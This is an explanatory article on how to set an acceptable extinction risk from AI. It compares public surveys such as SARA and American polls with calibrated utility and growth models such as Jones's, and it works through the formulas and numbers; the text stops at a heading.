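# Acceptable extinction risk from AI: asking people directly or calculating it from utility models

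## What an acceptable extinction risk is and the two ways to find it

An acceptable extinction risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the largest chance of human extinction that a person or a society would knowingly take for AI's potential benefits. These include much faster economic growth and medicines that lengthen life. The danger is that systems more capable than their makers escape human control and everyone dies. The acceptable risk is zero for someone who would give up all of AI to avoid the faintest danger, and close to 100% for someone who would take any gamble short of certain death. Most people presumably fall somewhere in between. There are two main ways to find a person's or a society's acceptable risk. Direct questioning means asking people in a survey what risk they would accept. The other method is to calculate the risk from an economic model of the tradeoff. The model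 must be calibrated, meaning its parameters are set from outside evidence, such as what people pay for safety in ordinary life.

Both methods estimate the risk cutoff, δ* (delta star), which is the one-time probability of extinction at which adopting AI and doing without it are equally good. Any lower risk is acceptable. A one-time risk can't be compared directly with an annual one, because a risk of 1% a year adds up to about 33% over 40 years.

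The cutoff, δ*, is the break-even point at which the danger cancels out the whole benefit of AI. If the cutoff is 5%, accepting a 3% risk is better than giving up AI for good, but waiting a few years for a version with a 1% risk might be better still. The Stanford economist Jones (2023), whose model is the main example of the calculated approach, argues in *The A.I. Dilemma* that delay may be the best choice for as long as safety work can still reduce the risk.

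### How much is too much, and how likely it is

A cutoff for acceptable risk doesn't predict how large the risk is. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish risk estimates, which measure a risk, from risk thresholds, which set how much risk is too much. Older industries routinely set such thresholds. US aviation guidance sets a limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent a safe landing. British nuclear regulators call a member of the public's risk of death unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. Checking whether a given aircraft or reactor meets its limit is a separate task.

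Estimates of the risk from AI vary widely. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer was a 5% chance of something like human extinction, though one of the four question wordings got 10%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The worried group, all specialists, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptical group, mostly forecasters with strong track records, put it at 0.12%. Such figures are hard to compare, partly because they describe different events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, for example, covers catastrophes that kill more than 10% of the world's population, which is far short of extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that a single probability is informative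 only when its time horizon, endpoint and assumptions about deployment are clear.

Even if everybody agreed on a cutoff of 5%, the worried group would still refuse the bargain and the sceptics would still take it, because their forecasts differ. Two people who both forecast 5% can also disagree if one has a cutoff of 2% and the other a cutoff of 30%. More forecasting would help with the first disagreement but not the second. Expected loss is the probability of an event multiplied by the average loss if it happens, and a forecast supplies only the probability. The value of humanity's future, and the value of AI's benefits compared with it, must come from another source.

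### The parts of the calculation

Expected utility is the standard way to compare gambles. It scores each outcome by how good life would be, weights each score by its probability and adds them up. Under expected utility theory, the best option is the one with the highest total. Suppose a person who earns $40,000 a year is offered a coin toss that would permanently double their income to $80,000 on heads or halve it to $20,000 on tails. The toss would raise their expected income to $50,000. But if life scores 10 points at $20,000, 20 at $40,000 and 30 at $80,000, the toss averages 20 points, the same as keeping the current income, so the two options tie.

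A utility function converts consumption (roughly, income) into points. The scores above use logarithmic (log) utility, under which every doubling of consumption adds the same number of points. Log utility belongs to the constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) family, which economists use more than any other. The family's general form is u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where c is consumption and ū is a constant that sets how much better life is than death. At γ = 1, the second term becomes log c.

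The curvature parameter γ measures how fast the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer. In this formula it also measures risk aversion. If γ rises from 1 to 2 and the scores for $20,000 and $40,000 stay the same, doubling to $80,000 adds 5 points instead of 10. The toss then averages 17.5, so the person should turn it down. Even unlimited income would score only 30. Utility with a ceiling like this is called bounded, and CRRA utility is bounded whenever γ is above 1. Log utility has no ceiling, so a large enough prize can outweigh almost any danger.

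The benefits of AI and the losses from extinction both stretch over centuries, so a model must discount future welfare before adding it up. The effective discount rate, r, is time preference (impatience) plus the death rate minus the birth rate. At r = 2%, a constant stream of welfare that lasts forever counts as much as 50 years of it undiscounted, and at r = 1%, as much as 100 years. A low rate gives more weight to a long future in which people would probably have grown richer even without AI.

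The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the amount people would pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of the cut. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to remove a danger that will kill one of them, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one death. *Valuing Life*, a textbook treatment, sets out the same arithmetic. *Measuring the Monetary Value of Lifesaving Programs* states the principle of welfare economics behind the method, which is that the benefit of a safety programme is the sum of what all the affected people would pay for it. Jones takes a VSL of about $10 million for a 40-year-old American with 40 years left, or $250,000 per year of life. Consumption per person is about $40,000 a year, so the value of a year of life, v, is roughly six years of average consumption.

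### The indifference condition

With these parts in hand the cutoff takes two lines. Give death a utility of zero. Without AI, welfare is some amount U₀. With AI, welfare is a larger amount U₁ if all goes well, which happens with probability 1 − δ, and zero if everyone dies. Expected welfare with AI is therefore (1 − δ) × U₁, and the cutoff is the δ that makes this equal to U₀:

1 − δ* = (welfare without AI) / (welfare with AI if all goes well)

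Suppose welfare is 100 without AI and 125 with it. Then 1 − δ* = 100/125 = 0.8, so the cutoff δ* is 20%. At that risk, an 80% chance of 125 has the same expected welfare as a certain 100.

Population size cancels out of the formula if it is the same in both cases, because everyone shares the gain and the loss. The formula is therefore the same for one person as for a whole society, although a person might count only welfare over the rest of their own life, while a society might include the welfare of people not yet born.

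The 25% in this example is a gain in welfare, which can require a far larger gain in income. If v is 6 and we ignore growth and discounting, consumption under log utility would have to rise to about four and a half times today's level to raise welfare by 25%. With γ = 2, no increase in consumption could raise welfare that much, because welfare has a ceiling only a sixth above today's level. The cutoff could therefore never exceed about 14%.

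The zero point matters just as much. In the coin toss nobody died, so adding 100 points to every score would have changed nothing. Once death is a possible outcome, the cutoff depends on how far present welfare is above death. If it were only 20 points above, the same gain of 25 points would give a cutoff of 1 − 20/45, or about 56%. The VSL is used to set this distance. People who pay a lot for small cuts in risk have a lot to lose, so their cutoff is low.

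### From accident records to questionnaires

Both methods go back to a debate in the 1960s and 1970s over how safe technology should be. In 1969, Chauncey Starr's *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* proposed inferring the answer from past behaviour, a method known as revealed preferences. Starr reasoned that society had reached tolerable balances of risk and benefit through trial, error and correction, so accident statistics should reveal which risks people accept for which benefits. Starr found that acceptable risk rose with roughly the cube of the benefit, and that people seemed to accept risks about 1,000 times greater from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from dangers imposed on them.

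Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, reanalyzed Starr's data and got different results. Part of the evidence for the cube rule was that miners' accident rates climbed steeply with their wages. When Otway and Cohen subtracted $2 an hour as ordinary pay for ordinary work, the curve became nearly a straight line. For voluntary activities they got a power of 1.8 instead of 3. For involuntary ones they got a sixth power, fitted to just three points. Starr had valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year, but another reasonable method gave $100. More fundamentally, they objected that accident records contain actual risks, while people act on the risks they perceive, often with poor information.

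In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues asked people directly instead. For *How safe is safe enough?*, 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, judged 30 activities and technologies. The participants mostly found current risks too high. Existing risks showed little relation to benefits, but the levels that participants called acceptable rose with benefit, which supported Starr's view. The results gave less support to the idea that acceptability depends mainly on whether a risk is voluntary. *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, a review of this line of research by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, also lists familiarity, control, fairness and the potential for catastrophe as influences.

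In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the study online with a more varied American sample and similar wording. They defined a risk as acceptable if it was "good enough", meaning that more safety would not be worth its cost. For each item, participants chose between "could be riskier", "presently acceptable" and "too risky", then wrote how many times riskier or safer it should be. The researchers told participants that the task was "difficult, if not impossible", and compared it to voting on laws about nuclear power or handguns.

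Some of the answers are odd. On average, participants wanted police work to be 12 to 15 times safer but wanted little change in the risk from handguns, which they rated the riskiest item on the list. These averages are geometric means, so the answers of people who wanted much stricter limits and those of people who wanted looser ones may have cancelled out.

Respondents in these studies gave their answers as multiples of a risk they already lived with. There is no agreed current level of extinction risk from AI to multiply, so a survey about it has to use actual probabilities, which are harder for people to work with. Researchers have since asked a sample of Australians about the AI risk.

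### Why a calibrated model is a further step

A calibrated model resembles Starr's method in that much of its evidence comes from behaviour. But Starr used the risks of existing technologies to judge broadly similar ones, whereas a calibrated model judges extinction risk, which nobody has ever bought or sold, by what people pay to avoid small private dangers.

The first difficulty is the size of the risk. In the VSL example, people paid $1,000 to avoid a risk of one in 10,000. At the same rate, avoiding a risk of one in ten would cost each person $1 million, or 25 years of consumption at $40,000 a year. Hardly anyone could pay that, so the estimate has to rely on a utility function, whose curvature nobody has observed over such a range. In the AI bargain, moreover, people would receive benefits in return for taking on a risk, so no budget limits the price they can ask, and with bounded utility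 there are risks for which no payment is enough. Even the evidence on small risks is somewhat unreliable. According to *Risk within Reason*, an article on how people handle danger, individuals have great difficulty telling a risk of one in ten million from one a hundred times larger.

Extinction may also be a different kind of loss. Jones's model treats the death of 10% of the population and a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent, since each person faces the same odds either way. Jones acknowledges that many people feel the two are different, and that this could justify lower cutoffs. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) gives one reason. People who care about their children can partly make up for their own mortality by having some, because they get some satisfaction from knowing that their offspring will live on and consume, and extinction takes that away. The VSL works well enough for someone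 who cares only about their own life, but it probably understates the loss for everyone else. It can't be used to work out by how much, because the people who pay for seat belts and smoke alarms expect the rest of the world to outlive them.

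## Asking people directly for the risk they would accept

A survey can put the death of everyone into the question itself, so it needs no extrapolation from seat belts and smoke alarms. But very few surveys have asked people how much risk from AI they would accept. The most useful so far is the 2025 edition of the Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA), in which researchers at the University of Queensland questioned 933 Australians. The Queensland psychologist Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports three results that bear on the risk cutoff:

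- Half the respondents wouldn't accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years.
- 80% would support a 10-year delay in advanced AI that cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority supported even 50-year delays.
- 94% expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation.

If we read the 1% and the aviation standard as cutoffs, they differ by a factor of thousands. Much of that gap comes from how each question works.

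### An open number

The simplest format asks people for the highest probability of human extinction they would accept in return for the benefits of AI. This gets more information from a single question than any other format, because each answer is one person's δ* and a few hundred answers give the distribution across the public.

The question has to spell out the benefits. Otherwise, one respondent may picture a better chatbot and another the end of ageing, and their answers won't be comparable. The researchers also have to choose between the median and the mean. Suppose 99 people answer 0.01% and one answers 50%. The median is 0.01%, but the mean is 0.51%, about 50 times as high. Open-ended questions about how likely extinction is have produced the same kind of skew. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 1,321 people answered one wording of the question, with a median of 5% and a mean of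 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The median is easier to defend for a public decision, because at least half of the respondents would accept any risk below it in exchange for the benefits.

Very small answers are hard to elicit because people tend to round to 1%, 5% or 10%, and few would think to write 0.003%. Some will write zero. In the standard formula, δ* is zero only if AI adds nothing to welfare, so a zero from someone who expects large benefits from AI is probably either a small number rounded down or a refusal to trade any risk of extinction for those benefits. A follow-up question can distinguish the two.

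Letting people choose from ranges makes a question easier to answer but can lose important detail. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a survey that asked the audience at a Harvard talk to choose a range for the likelihood of an AI catastrophe. The median answer before the talk was in the 40–60% range, far above the researchers' 5%. The paper lists the use of ranges as one possible reason for the gap, among others such as a self-selected audience. If the survey had instead asked for the highest risk people would accept, ranges 20 points wide would be nearly useless if half the public would answer below 1%.

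### A yes or no to one gamble

Most people find it easier to judge an offer than to name the highest risk they would accept. A survey can instead state a risk and a benefit and ask whether they would take the offer. If they say yes, their highest acceptable risk is at least the stated one, and otherwise it is lower.

SARA's 1% result has this form. Since half the sample refused, the median cutoff for that prize is about 1%. With 933 people in the sample, the random error in the share who refused is only about three percentage points either way. The result doesn't show how far above or below 1% each person's cutoff is. A person who refused 1% might accept 0.9%, or might refuse even one in a billion.

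The figure also applies only to one particular set of benefits and one particular harm. The benefits exclude higher incomes, which are the main benefit in growth models. The harm is a "catastrophic" risk, and Noetel's article mentions biological weapons and nuclear strikes but doesn't specify a death toll. The Forecasting Research Institute counts the death of more than 10% of humanity as a catastrophe. If SARA's respondents imagined something on that scale, their cutoff for human extinction is presumably lower than 1%. Readers who want to use the number can check the wording against the technical report of 26 November 2025, which the University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) cites as the survey's full write-up.

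Some of the refusals may have little to do with the cutoff. Only 23% of the respondents trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe, and 74% worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. People with those views may assume that the true risk is higher than the stated 1%. They may also doubt that they would live longer themselves.

Others may refuse a risk below their cutoff because they would rather wait for a safer version. A question meant to measure δ* therefore has to rule out waiting, which makes it less realistic.

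Offering everyone the same gamble gives only one point on the distribution. To get more points, researchers can divide the sample at random and offer each group a different risk. If 70% accept at 0.1%, 50% at 1% and 20% at 10%, then about 20% of the public has a cutoff between 0.1% and 1%, and about 30% has one between 1% and 10%. Smaller groups make each estimate less precise. With three groups of 311 people, the random error on each share rises to nearly six points.

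### A ladder of rising risks

A ladder presents each person with the same gamble at several risks, for example 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 10%. A respondent who accepts 0.1% and refuses 1% has a cutoff between the two. This gives a narrower range for each person's cutoff than a single yes-or-no question, and a few hundred respondents are enough to show the spread of opinion.

The risk levels on the ladder influence the answers. People who have no firm number in mind tend to treat the middle of a scale as the normal place to stop, so a ladder from 1% to 50% will probably produce higher cutoffs than one from 0.001% to 5%. The starting point can matter too, since someone who has just accepted 0.1% may feel that 1% is only one more step. Researchers can measure these effects by giving random groups different ladders, or by starting half the sample at the top.

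The lowest rung needs special care because everyone who refuses it ends up in one group, whether their cutoff is just under that rung or zero. If a ladder started at 1% and got SARA's result, half the sample would be in that group. We would have detailed measurements of the other half's cutoffs, but would know only that this group's were below 1%. Rungs spaced by factors of ten cover the low end much better than evenly spaced ones, although they rely on people noticing the difference between 0.01% and 0.001%.

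### A trade of delay against risk

Many people who would never agree to gamble with extinction will say how long they would wait for a safer technology. Governments also face this choice between speed and safety more often than a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports a simple version without probabilities, in which 77% of Americans wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs, and 23% wanted speed even if it led to mistakes. SARA's version gives numbers for both sides of the trade-off.

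Support for a delay doesn't give a cutoff directly, because someone who would accept a high risk if they had to may still prefer a lower one. But it does give an upper limit. Suppose the danger comes at the moment society adopts AI, and welfare per year is constant before and after. Let s be the share of all discounted future welfare without AI that falls within the delay. With an effective discount rate r and a delay of T years, s = 1 − e^(−rT). Let G be welfare with AI divided by welfare without it, so that δ* = 1 − 1/G. Adopting now at a 5% risk is worth 0.95 × G. Waiting and then adopting at a 0.5% risk is worth s + (1 − s) × 0.995 × G. If we set the two equal and solve for the cutoff, we get

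δ* = 0.5% + 4.5%/s

People should support the delay if their cutoff is below this value and oppose it otherwise. At r = 2%, ten years contain about 18% of discounted welfare, and the limit is about 25%. So the 80% of Australians who backed the 10-year delay may have cutoffs anywhere from zero to 25%. This finding is weak and is compatible with half of them taking the 1% gamble.

If the 50-year delay reduced risk by the same amount, s would be about 63% and the limit would fall to just under 8%. A majority of respondents would then have cutoffs below 8%. These results depend heavily on the discount rate. At r = 1%, the two limits rise to about 48% and 12%. A respondent who cares only about their own life and expects to die within 50 years would neither benefit from AI after the delay nor face its danger. For that person s is 1, and supporting the delay means having a cutoff below 5%.

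Few respondents will have reasoned like this. Some probably used the 50-year question to say that safety matters. A survey would have to offer delays of 100 or 200 years, or much smaller reductions in risk, to find out whether they were weighing delay against risk at all. If nearly everyone still accepted a 50-year wait to cut the risk from 5% to 4.9%, the answers would be useless for estimating a cutoff.

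### A comparison with flying

The last common format avoids probabilities by asking people to compare AI with something they know. The aviation standard is easy to grasp, and most people approve of it. But "as safe as flying" has no time period or unit, and the acceptable risk it implies changes enormously with the choice of either.

Noetel puts the risk of death at one in 30 million per flight and the toll at about 150 deaths a year. These figures are consistent if the risk is for each passenger on each flight, because 150 times 30 million is 4.5 billion, roughly the number of passengers that airlines carry in a year. The toll varies widely from year to year. According to AIN's *ICAO Flags Safety Risks as Traffic Sets Record* (2025), accidents on scheduled flights killed 72 people in 2023 and 296 in 2024. Ten of the more than 37 million departures in 2024 ended in a fatal accident, so about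 one flight in 3.7 million killed someone on board.

Extinction would kill everyone, including people who never fly, so the fairest comparison is with aviation deaths spread over the whole population. With 150 deaths a year among 8 billion people, each person's annual risk is about two in 100 million. The table below converts some AI risks to the same unit by spreading them evenly over the 75 years to 2100.

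| Risk | Deaths per million people per year | Multiple of the airline figure |
|---|---|---|
| Airline accidents, spread over everyone | 0.019 | 1 |
| Airline accidents, for someone who takes 20 flights a year | 0.67 | 36 |
| 2% chance by 2100 of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity | 27 | 1,400 |
| 1% chance by 2100 of extinction | 133 | 7,100 |
| 2% chance by 2100 of extinction | 267 | 14,000 |

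The conversion helps to test Noetel's claim that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than flying. The article gives the risk per flight, one in 30 million, alongside forecasts of a 2% to 12% chance of catastrophe by 2100. Dividing 2% by one in 30 million gives 600,000, so the 4,000 must come from a different calculation. Noetel also compares the danger to five Dreamliners crashing every day. At about 300 people per aircraft, that is roughly 550,000 deaths a year, or about 3,700 times the 150 from flying. The 4,000 therefore seems to be a ratio of expected deaths per year, although the article places it right after the risk per flight.

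The figure of 4,000 is reasonable as a ratio of expected deaths. It falls between the table's figures for a 2% chance of losing a tenth of humanity and a 2% chance of losing everyone, and it would be exact if the catastrophe killed about 28% of people. But the ratio depends almost entirely on an assumed death toll, and raising the forecast from 2% to 12% would multiply it by six. Noetel's wider argument does not depend on this ratio. If half the public refuses a 1% risk even for a very large benefit, then a forecast risk of 2% is already too high for half the public.

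The 94% figure is also hard to reconcile with the answers to the 1% gamble. If 94% of a sample want AI to be as safe as flying and half would accept a 1% risk of extinction, at least 44% must have given both answers. Spread over 75 years, a 1% chance of extinction is about 7,000 times the airline risk. The two answers may still be consistent, because the gamble offered a huge prize and the aviation question offered none. People can reasonably expect ordinary AI products to be very safe and still take a larger risk to end climate change and live 20 years longer. If so, the 94% figure reflects what people expect of a well-run industry, and it can't serve as a cutoff because nobody had to give anything up.

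### Polls that leave out the trade

Pollsters asked Americans about AI and human survival many times in 2026, but almost none of the results can be turned into a maximum acceptable risk. The closest came from a survey of 2,064 adults that the London firm Public First conducted for Politico on 13–15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 48% said AI is already "good enough" and development should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted it to continue because of the benefits. In the same poll, 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate.

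People may want a pause because they think the risk is high or because they would accept only a low risk. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that 70% of Kamala Harris's voters in the 2024 election saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Donald Trump's. Harris voters were also more likely to want a pause (58% to 44%) and less likely to want to continue (28% to 40%). We can't tell from the poll whether the two groups would accept different levels of risk or only estimate the risk differently.

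The poll does give weak evidence that some cutoffs are fairly high. Since 63% saw at least a moderate risk and only 48% chose a pause, at least 15% of adults saw such a risk and didn't choose a pause. But "moderate" could mean 2% to one person and 40% to another. If the poll had asked for numbers, each answer would have put a limit on that respondent's cutoff. For example, someone who forecasts a 10% risk and would rather continue than give up AI for good must have a cutoff of at least 10%.

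Small changes in the options can change the results a lot. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. In the same month, the firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill to pause advanced AI temporarily and ban superintelligent programs permanently. Common Dreams reported that 68% supported the bill and 25% opposed it. A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the dangers of AI, found that just under two-thirds of American adults favoured an immediate pause until safety is proven. Many respondents would probably count a risk of one in a million as proof of safety, and some might accept one in a thousand, even though the phrase suggests a cutoff of zero.

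The remaining polls measure worry or belief. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports that 73% of respondents are concerned about a potential threat to human survival. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten Americans want the government to prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. In Australia, Roy Morgan found in October 2025 that 25% of adults believed AI presents a risk of human extinction in the next 20 years, up from 20% in 2023. Even a one in 10,000 chance is a risk, so it is unclear whether the other 75% thought extinction was impossible or just unlikely.

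People may also not fully mean these answers. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered American voters polled in May and June 2026 said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Perhaps these voters think a government could do nothing about it. It seems at least as likely that they agreed with an alarming statement because doing so had no consequences for them, which is also true of accepting or refusing an imaginary gamble.

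### Insensitivity to small probabilities

The most serious problem with direct questioning is that people's answers barely change when the probabilities do. Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001), in *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, told participants about a chemical plant and the chance that an accident there would kill people living nearby. Different groups read different chances, some 100 times higher than others, yet judged the plant about equally safe. Each participant saw only one number, and one in 100,000 and one in ten million both sounded small. The groups' judgements differed only when the researchers supplied detailed comparisons with other dangers, such as car accidents.

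People also respond too little to the size of a risk when they name a price. If a safety device that removes a risk of one in 100,000 is worth $50 to someone, a device that removes a risk of ten in 100,000 should be worth nearly $500, as long as these sums are small compared with their income. Hammitt and Graham (1999), in *Willingness to Pay for Health Protection*, reviewed earlier surveys on health risks and found that the amounts people offered usually rose much less than this, if they rose at all. Since the value of a statistical life (VSL) is the payment divided by the risk reduction, the VSL from a survey depends heavily on the size of the reduction it asks about. This is one reason economists often prefer evidence from what people do, such as the extra pay that workers accept for dangerous jobs.

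Experiments with gambles for money show a milder version. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, fitted a formula for the weight w that people give to a probability p. For losses it is

w(p) = p^0.69 / (p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69)^(1/0.69)

Under this formula, a 1% chance of a loss has a weight of about 4%. Someone whose considered cutoff is 3% might therefore refuse a 1% gamble in a survey. In SARA's delay question, the risks of 5% and 0.5% get weights of about 11% and 2.5%. This makes waiting more attractive, because the drop of 4.5 percentage points feels like nearly nine, even though the tenfold cut feels like only a four- or fivefold one. Tversky and Kahneman worked with chances of 1% and above and with modest sums of money, so the formula is only a rough guide to smaller probabilities, and nobody knows how well it applies to extinction.

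Suppose another random group had answered SARA's question with the risk set at 0.1% instead of 1%. If only a quarter of them had refused, rather than half as before, the size of the risk would have affected people's answers, and a median cutoff of about 1% would be a sensible reading. If half had refused again, the median would appear to be 0.1%, and a third group asked about a 0.01% risk might have lowered it to 0.01%. The respondents would then have been reacting to the idea of gambling with catastrophe, and the median would reflect the researchers' choice of risk more than anybody's δ*.

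### Aids and consistency checks

The usual remedy is to give people something to compare the number with. One aid is a risk ladder, a chart that ranks familiar dangers from the very unlikely, such as lightning, to the common, such as heart disease. It is unrelated to the ladder of gambles described earlier. Corso, Hammitt and Graham (2001), in *Valuing Mortality-Risk Reduction*, tested several aids in a survey about car safety. The amounts people said they would pay didn't respond reliably to the size of the risk reduction unless they had an aid, such as a chart on a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the risk by the same factor. An array of dots worked best, and the amounts came close to rising in proportion to the risk reduction.

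So this insensitivity can be reduced, and a survey on AI could use the same tools. It could show respondents a page of 10,000 dots, with 100 in red for a 1% risk or one in red for 0.01%. These aids make the probability clearer, but a respondent who understands exactly how small 0.01% is may still have no settled view of how bad it would be if nobody survived. A standard risk ladder doesn't help with this, because every danger on it kills people one at a time or in small groups and leaves survivors. AI's position on the ladder can also suggest an answer, especially if it is next to a risk that everybody tolerates.

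Consistency checks show whether the answers are worth using. The split-sample design tests whether a group that faces a lower risk accepts it more often. Checks on individuals are stricter. Someone who names 5% as their highest acceptable risk and then turns down the same bargain at 3% has contradicted themselves. Someone who accepts a one-time risk of 33% but refuses 1% a year for 40 years, which is about the same total risk, has also contradicted themselves if they count deaths late in that period as no worse than early ones. The survey can also offer a smaller benefit. A person who would accept at most a 2% risk for 20 extra years of life should accept less risk for five.

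Researchers then have to decide what to do with respondents who contradict themselves. Dropping them makes the remaining answers more consistent, but the people left are likely to be more comfortable with numbers than the general public and may have different cutoffs as a result. It is better to show respondents the contradiction and let them revise whichever answer they like less. This requires an interview or a long questionnaire, and the final numbers will partly reflect reasoning that respondents learned from the researchers.

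## Deriving the acceptable risk from a growth model

A growth model avoids the trouble people have with small probabilities, because nobody has to react to one. Jones builds two models. In the first, a society decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but could kill everyone in any given year. In the second, the society faces a single gamble, and the solution is the risk cutoff δ*. In both, the decision-maker is a "social planner", economists' term for an imaginary person who maximises total expected welfare.

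### How long to run a dangerous AI

Suppose each year of running the AI raises consumption per person at a rate g and carries a risk δ of extinction. After T years, consumption has grown from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the chance that humanity is still alive is e^(−δT). To keep things simple, Jones lets all of this happen at once. Society chooses T, the disaster either strikes or doesn't, and the survivors consume the higher amount forever. Expected welfare is

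e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT)) × N/ρ

where N is the number of people and ρ is time preference. (Dividing a constant yearly amount by ρ gives its total discounted value.)

One more year of AI cuts the chance of survival by a fraction δ and raises consumption by a fraction g. The effect on utility depends on v, the value of a year of life in years of consumption. Formally, v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c) × c), where u′(c) is the extra utility from one more unit of consumption. It follows that a 1% rise in consumption raises utility by 1/v percent. Another year of AI is therefore worth the danger as long as g/v is greater than δ, and the planner should stop when

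v(c) = g/δ

Jones sets g at 10%, about five times the growth rate of American incomes over the past 150 years. With v at 6, the first year of AI raises utility at a rate of about 1.7%, which more than makes up for a 1% risk of extinction. But v rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra consumption. Once v reaches 10, another year adds only 1% to utility and the planner switches the AI off. With γ = 2, this happens when consumption is 57% above today's level, after about four and a half years and a total risk of 4.4%. (With log utility it takes 40 years, and the total risk is about one in three.)

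If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, the planner never switches the AI on, since even the first year adds only 1.7% to utility. Jones describes both risk figures as "completely made up", and expert forecasts are far too imprecise to distinguish between them. The first model is useful for understanding the tradeoff, but I don't expect anyone to set policy with it.

The 4.4% is the total risk at which the planner does best, not the highest risk the planner would accept. The planner is still better off at 4.4%. Utility has risen from 6 to about 6.36, so the break-even risk for the same 57% gain would be 5.7%.

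### Why population and discounting cancel out

Neither N nor ρ appears in the stopping rule, because both scale the value of the extra consumption and the loss from extinction in the same proportion. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Robust Longterm Comparisons* (2024), shows that this holds much more widely. Suppose a technology multiplies everyone's utility by the same factor k at every future date, and humanity survives its development with probability s. If the future is worth V without the technology, developing it is worth s × k × V, which equals V when s = 1/k. This break-even probability doesn't depend on V, or on any assumptions about discounting, future population or later extinction risks, provided the technology doesn't change them.

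By this rule, a technology that made life ten times better would justify a 90% risk of extinction. Ord finds this a little disconcerting, and points out that a slower and more careful route to the same technology may require a much smaller sacrifice. In Jones's model with γ = 2, consumption alone can't justify such a risk, because no amount of it can raise utility above 7/6 of today's level.

The rule also requires k to be the same at every date, but ordinary economic growth makes it vary. If people would have become richer anyway, AI improves their lives much more in the near future than later on, so the answer depends on how heavily the planner weighs each period. Tom Houlden's forum post *'The AI Dilemma'* (2024), named after Jones's paper, spreads the risk over time and adds 2% annual growth outside the years when the AI runs. For utility very close to logarithmic, the best number of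 years to run the AI falls from 37 to 15 in one case. In other cases it falls to zero.

We can see why by taking γ = 2 and a discount rate of 2%. Without ordinary growth, total welfare is 6/0.02 = 300 points per person. A year of AI adds 10% to consumption from then on, which is worth about 5 points, while a 1% risk of losing 300 points is an expected loss of 3. With ordinary growth at 2%, a year of AI raises consumption only 8% above what it would have been anyway, and people are richer when they get most of the extra consumption, so the gain is worth about 2 points. Total welfare is also higher, at 325 points, so the 1% risk is now an expected loss of 3.25 points, which exceeds the gain, and the planner leaves the AI off.

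### The one-time gamble

Jones's second model includes ordinary growth from the start and replaces the annual risk with a single risk at the moment of adoption, so δ is now a one-time probability. Society can adopt AI or do without it forever. If all goes well, AI permanently raises growth to 10% a year, but there is a small chance that it kills everyone at the outset. Jones (2025) calls this choice "the Oppenheimer Question" in the lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. The model solves for the acceptable risk, so it doesn't need a forecast of the actual risk.

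Consumption per person grows at a rate g, and the population changes at a constant rate equal to births minus deaths. Together with time preference, these rates make up the effective discount rate r. Welfare is the discounted sum of everybody's utility at every future date:

U = N₀ × ∫ e^(−rt) × u(c₀e^(gt)) dt

where N₀ is today's population and the integral runs from now to infinity. The yearly utility, u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), has two parts, and we can add them up separately. If we set today's consumption to 1 and take γ above 1, welfare per person alive today is

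U/N₀ = ū/r − 1/[(γ − 1)(r + (γ − 1)g)]

The first term is what welfare would be if everyone's utility were at its ceiling from the first day. The second is the shortfall, which is the welfare people miss while their utility is below that ceiling. Growth appears only in the second term, so however fast AI makes the economy grow, it can only shrink the shortfall.

The indifference condition then gives

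δ* = 1 − U(without AI)/U(with AI)

### Why the formula needs ū

With γ = 2 and no ū, utility would be −1/c, which is negative at every level of consumption. Death has a utility of zero, so being alive would be worse than being dead however rich people became. In the case worked out below, welfare would be −25 without AI and −8.33 with it. The planner would prefer extinction, with welfare of zero, to either outcome, and the formula for δ* would give −200%.

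Adding ū raises the whole utility curve, and v determines by how much. For CRRA utility with γ above 1, the definition of v gives v(c) = ū × c^(γ−1) − 1/(γ − 1). With c = 1 and γ = 2, this simplifies to v = ū − 1, so if v is 6, ū must be 7. Today's utility is then 7 − 1 = 6, and the ceiling on utility is 7.

If we change γ, we have to recalculate ū so that v still matches the evidence. A spreadsheet version of the model will do this automatically if ū is a formula that depends on v and γ.

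### A worked case

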